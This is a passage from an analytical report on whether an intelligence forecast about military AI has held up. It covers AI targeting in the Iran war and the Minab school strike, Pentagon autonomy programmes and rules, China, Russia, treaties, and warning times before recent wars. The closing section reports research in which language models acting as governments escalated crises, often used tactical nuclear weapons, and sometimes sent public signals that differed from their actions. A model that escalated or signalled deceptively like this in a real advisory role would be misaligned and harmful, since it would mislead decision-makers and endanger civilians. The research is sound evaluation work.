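The US military had built up its list of fixed targets in Iran over decades, and Albergotti reported that it used AI mostly for unknown or moving targets. The thousand strikes on the first day therefore depended at least as much on years of preparation and on having enough aircraft and missiles ready as on AI. AI probably contributed more to the hunt for individuals. Thomas Withington of RUSI, a British defence think tank, told The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that AI greatly speeds up tracking a person through phone signals, which matters when there is little time to strike.

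Accounts from the people in charge of the war support the NIC's claim that militaries would need AI to make sense of their data. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, said that AI helped leaders to "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy could react. However, his praise for his own command's tools is not a measurement of their effect. The war is also weaker evidence about escalation than the pace of bombing suggests, because the NIC was concerned with wars that grow faster than leaders intend, and these leaders had planned a large attack from the start.

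### The strike on the school in Minab

At around 10:45 a.m. local time on the first day of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, and a pharmacy next to it. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other death counts range from 156, including 120 children, to at least 175. The weapon was a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States is known to have used in this war, according to Just Security.

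The school stood beside or within a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The best-supported explanation for the strike is that US intelligence still listed the whole site as military. Just Security traced the error to outdated coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which no one verified before it went into the strike coordinates. There were clues that the site had changed. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, Iranian business listings included the school, and the US military missed a note identifying the building as a school, according to The Decoder.

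In July, CNN reported that senior officials had also bypassed alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). CNN's three sources said the officials had done this for "expediency" and believed it had directly contributed to the strike. Their account fits with the outdated records and explains why nobody corrected them in time.

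The evidence for over-reliance on AI is weaker. O'Connor lists it among the causes given in press reports that cite US officials, but officials told The New York Times in March that the strike was probably the result of a common human error and that new technology was unlikely to be at fault. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, agreed and thought the compound had come from the old target list. GZERO Media noted that people had begun to blame AI without evidence that the military had used it for this strike. None of these reports shows that someone accepted a software recommendation in place of a check, which would be needed to establish over-reliance.

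AI could still have contributed indirectly. If software lets a military prepare many more strikes, commanders may feel more pressure to skip re-verification, which is slow. The sources cited "expediency," which is consistent with this, but they did not say what the hurry was for.

The Pentagon's inquiry could resolve much of this. A general from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version of the report in April, and CENTCOM has held it since, according to lawmakers cited in a CNN report carried by KEYT. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were asking for the findings. In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections,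 according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The elections were on November 3, and the Pentagon had still not released the report by November 26.

### Human checks and the missing comparison

US procedure gives reviewers more time than the 20 seconds described in Gaza. In the 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike, staff review the target again and can request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images. Nobody has said publicly whether staff requested one for Minab. Spending 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours, a manageable workload that 21 people could complete in two eight-hour days.

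Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the material and that this will lead to mistakes. Reviewers may also trust a quick, confident recommendation too readily, a tendency called automation bias. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argued that analysts therefore need to know when to question the software. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, was more concerned about what happens after a strike. Lewis said that a military that does not assess the results cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

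Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made the Minab mistake, because it can search far more information than a human team. A routine comparison with online maps might have found the school. But Air Force Times cited Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Those figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, and they measure how well Maven recognises objects, not whether it can tell a school from a barracks.

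None of this evidence shows how many targets the two militaries would have found without AI, or how many civilians they would have killed. People also make deadly mistakes without AI. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. In Gaza, the Israeli military adopted Lavender's lists at the same time as it accepted more civilian deaths per strike, so we cannot tell from the death toll how many deaths were due to the software and how many to the policy. A fair comparison would need error rates for lists made with and without AI under the same rules of engagement.

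The military result in Iran is easier to judge. By July, Cooper had told the White House that the target list was "mostly exhausted", according to Axios's sources. In late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region, and the Strait of Hormuz remained effectively closed to most tankers. Arquilla (2026) concluded in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power had failed again, even with AI. Feldstein thought that leaders had confused the speed and number of strikes with victory. So far the war fits the NIC's expectation that deadlier combat would not necessarily be more decisive.

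## Military programmes, rules and crisis simulations

The wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran have left largely untested two of the NIC's claims, that speed would push militaries to automate decisions and that it would make unintended escalation more likely. Budgets and official rules show how far governments are preparing to let machines make decisions. The evidence on escalation comes from how recent wars began and from simulated crises.

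### Requests, appropriations and systems in use

In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within two years, mainly to deter China. By the deadline the Pentagon had received only hundreds, according to press reports. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) then absorbed the programme. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much.

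Only $1 billion of that request was in the ordinary budget. The Pentagon placed the other $53.6 billion in a proposed reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, as the Pentagon is now called, gives the breakdown.

| Purpose | Request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion | 31% |
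| Defence against enemy drones | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Logistics under attack | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Software that lets machines work together | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Personnel, training and exercises | $4.3 billion | 8% |

The headline figure is therefore a poor measure of funding for automated decisions. More than half of the money was for logistics and defence against drones, and even the software in the fourth row does not necessarily choose targets.

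Congress is unlikely to grant most of the request. Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the full reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senator Chris Coons said Congress had run out of time for one, Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons*. A Senate draft summarised in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* would give the DAWG an extra $3 billion, which is 13 times its 2026 budget but less than 6 per cent of the request. In mid-November the Pentagon was still running on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that mostly holds spending at the previous year's level.

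The most important US system already in use is Maven, software used in much of the planning for strikes in Iran. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a programme of record, which normally brings regular funding. According to CSIS, he also in effect made it central to the Pentagon's plan to link sensors and weapons across the armed services.

Bondar and Mande argue in the same paper that US software remains fragmented. The Navy and the Air Force are each building their own version of that network, while the Army has a Maven contract and a separate command programme. Drone makers add their own control software, which works only with their products. Maven was designed to show where the enemy is and would need new functions to plan missions and direct thousands of drones. In May 2026 the Army brought manufacturers together for a programming sprint, Operation Jailbreak,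 to make their systems exchange data.

Bondar and Mande want a single government-owned system with the DAWG in charge, which not everyone will accept. But their list of parallel programmes points to a practical limit on automation, since software cannot coordinate weapons it cannot communicate with.

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon wants it to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027. An internal memo set a January 7 deadline for nominating a commander (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

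In *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, Oliverio (2026) quotes Hegseth giving speed as the reason: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." But he was talking about how slowly the Pentagon buys equipment, whereas the NIC's claim was about decisions in combat.

### Rules on human judgment

Directive 3000.09 has been the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It does not ban any particular weapon, as Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) when it was last updated.

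The policy also exempts some supervised defensive weapons from that senior review, including those that protect bases and ships from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The US military had therefore accepted automation for speed well before the NIC's forecast. It had also seen the danger in 2003, when Patriot batteries operating largely automatically during the invasion of Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

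On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline was September 3, but no revised text appears to be public, so it is unclear what, if anything, has changed. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned Hegseth in a letter that a hasty revision could shorten testing or weaken human judgment.

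Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon to cover software that directs weapons as well as the weapons themselves. A program like Maven would then fall under the directive once it could choose targets and launch strikes without approval. Tan (2026) favours a more limited update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

Congress has also been considering rules. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require a way for operators to stop an autonomous weapon, records of how it selected its targets, and a register of failures and near misses. The bill would also bar the military from letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but not from using AI in choosing nuclear targets. The House committee's version left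 more to the Pentagon.

The senators were reacting partly to Hegseth's order in January that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took what Liang called unprecedented coercive action against the company. This is the clearest evidence that the Pentagon wants to keep the option of delegating lethal decisions, though it does not show that the Pentagon has done so.

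### China and Russia

China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and Chinese strategists expect AI to speed up command as well as weapons. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 AI-related contract awards from Chinese military procurement records for 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were prominent among the suppliers, but many private firms and civilian universities also won contracts.

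These awards show what the Chinese military is buying, but they do not show whether its units can use it in combat. The same is true of the drones and robotic vehicles it displayed at its September 2025 parade in Beijing.

Chinese experts also have doubts. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles and found worries about poor data, vulnerable networks and unreliable systems. Some writers, like the NIC, feared that military AI could cause escalation. The Communist Party's insistence on controlling the army may make it reluctant to delegate to machines, although leaders who distrust junior officers might prefer software.

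Russia has learned more from the front than from its long-term plans. According to CSIS, it has effectively shelved a command network it had worked on for twenty years, in favour of simpler tools such as Glaz/Groza, which civilians developed and drone units now use. It is also urgently building Svod, its counterpart to Ukraine's Delta. In November 2025 Russian officials announced that Russia had formed a separate branch for unmanned systems. The V2U drone may already choose its own targets, but Russia's published plans reveal little about which decisions its commanders will hand over to machines.

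The NIC was therefore right about the pressure to automate, at least in these three countries. The evidence that governments have automated in response to that pressure is strongest for navigation, data analysis and missile defence, and much weaker for decisions to kill people.

### Treaties and joint statements

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. A group of government experts had until 2026 to propose elements of a possible agreement, and the convention's review conference was scheduled for November of that year. The CCW works by consensus, so any major military power can block a binding rule. Even a protocol adopted at the conference could not take effect by December, because protocols take effect six months after 20 states have accepted them.

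Most countries want faster progress on rules for autonomous weapons. In November 2025, 156 states voted for a resolution on these weapons in a UN General Assembly committee, and five voted against it, including the United States and Russia. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in Spain endorsed its declaration. The United States and China were among those that did not.

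In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

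A promise of human control is also hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs a human's approval may look identical to one that does not, and a software update could remove the need for approval. Rules have lagged behind the technology, as the NIC predicted.

### Warning before four wars

If the NIC was right about faster escalation, recent wars should have started with less warning or grown more quickly. Four wars between states provide a rough comparison.

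| War | Visible warning | Early course |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine, February 2022 | About three months of public US warnings | Invasion on several fronts on the first day |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | 15 days after an attack in Kashmir | Strikes on air bases by the fourth day, then a ceasefire |
| Israel and Iran, June 2025 | About two days after the US began withdrawing embassy staff | US strikes on the tenth day, ceasefire on the twelfth |
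| US, Israel and Iran, February 2026 | Several weeks of open US military build-up | More than 1,000 targets struck in 24 hours, Iranian retaliation the same day |

Warning times have not steadily shortened. Russia and the United States both moved large forces into position in view of satellites and journalists, and observers were uncertain whether their leaders would attack. Israel's June 2025 attack on Iran fits the NIC's argument best, because Israeli agents had smuggled drones into Iran beforehand. But diplomacy also helped Israel surprise Iran in an ordinary way, since US and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days later.

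India's response times do not support the forecast either. India retaliated 11 days after the attack on its soldiers at Uri in 2016, 12 days after the Pulwama bombing in 2019 and 15 days after the 2025 attack. Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force in a few hours in 1967, so fast opening strikes are not new.

The 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan is still the most worrying case. It went further than the clashes of 2016 and 2019, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. He had a political interest in stressing the danger, and the BrahMos is supersonic rather than hypersonic. But if his account is accurate, decision times were already as short as the NIC feared.

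Three years earlier, in March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos missile into Pakistan, and Pakistan did not retaliate. The two countries were not in a crisis at the time, so Pakistan may not show the same restraint during one. All four wars in the table began with deliberate decisions, and there is no public evidence that software made any of them.

### Language models in simulated crises

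Researchers have tried to study escalation by having language models act as governments. Juan-Pablo Rivera and five co-authors tested five models in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). In each run, copies of one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to a nuclear strike, and another model described the consequences. The team ran three scenarios ten times each: one began with no conflict, one with an invasion and one with a cyberattack.

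All five models tended to escalate, often in sudden jumps. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. The size of such a rise depends on the researchers' scoring, which gave a nuclear strike 60 points and military posturing 4. Nuclear strikes were rare, except with a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions or behave safely.

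That study had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts, who played in teams advising the US president in a crisis with China over Taiwan. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but could be more aggressive, and they changed with the instructions. The models also simulated people poorly. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the discussions it generated were unrealistically harmonious.

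In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), Benjamin Jensen and colleagues tested seven newer models on 400 expert-written scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model they tested recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter showed in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that two simple, non-technical changes greatly reduced escalation in a wargame from an earlier study. This suggests that some of the escalation came from how researchers had set up the task.

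In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games, although all-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands.

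If the games were independent trials, 20 out of 21 would put the true rate between 76 and almost 100 per cent. That range accounts only for chance, not for the effect of different rules, which was large. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost when a game had no fixed end, but became far more aggressive and won most of its games when there was a deadline. A known final turn, which real crises seldom have, rewards a player for striking late, when the opponent has little time to respond.

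A language model's moves are weak evidence of how governments would act, because the model has no population to lose and may be continuing a familiar kind of story, since histories and novels focus on crises that escalated. Governments also have advisers, rival departments and armed forces that may object to a decision or delay it. These studies mostly leave out what the NIC saw as the main cause of danger, because they do not vary how fast weapons arrive or how much of the response is automatic.

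A wargame with human experts, described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), came closer to doing so. Players commanded forces with varying degrees of autonomy, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. This result supports the NIC's reasoning, but it comes from a single game, reported a year before the forecast.

Simulations with language models are more useful for testing the models. Military staffs already use such models to summarise intelligence, and may later ask them for options in a crisis. Repeated games can show whether a model tends to recommend force, whether small changes in wording alter its advice and whether a safeguard works. Researchers could test the NIC's claim more directly by giving human teams the same crisis and varying whether they receive a model's advice and whether they have an hour or five minutes to decide.
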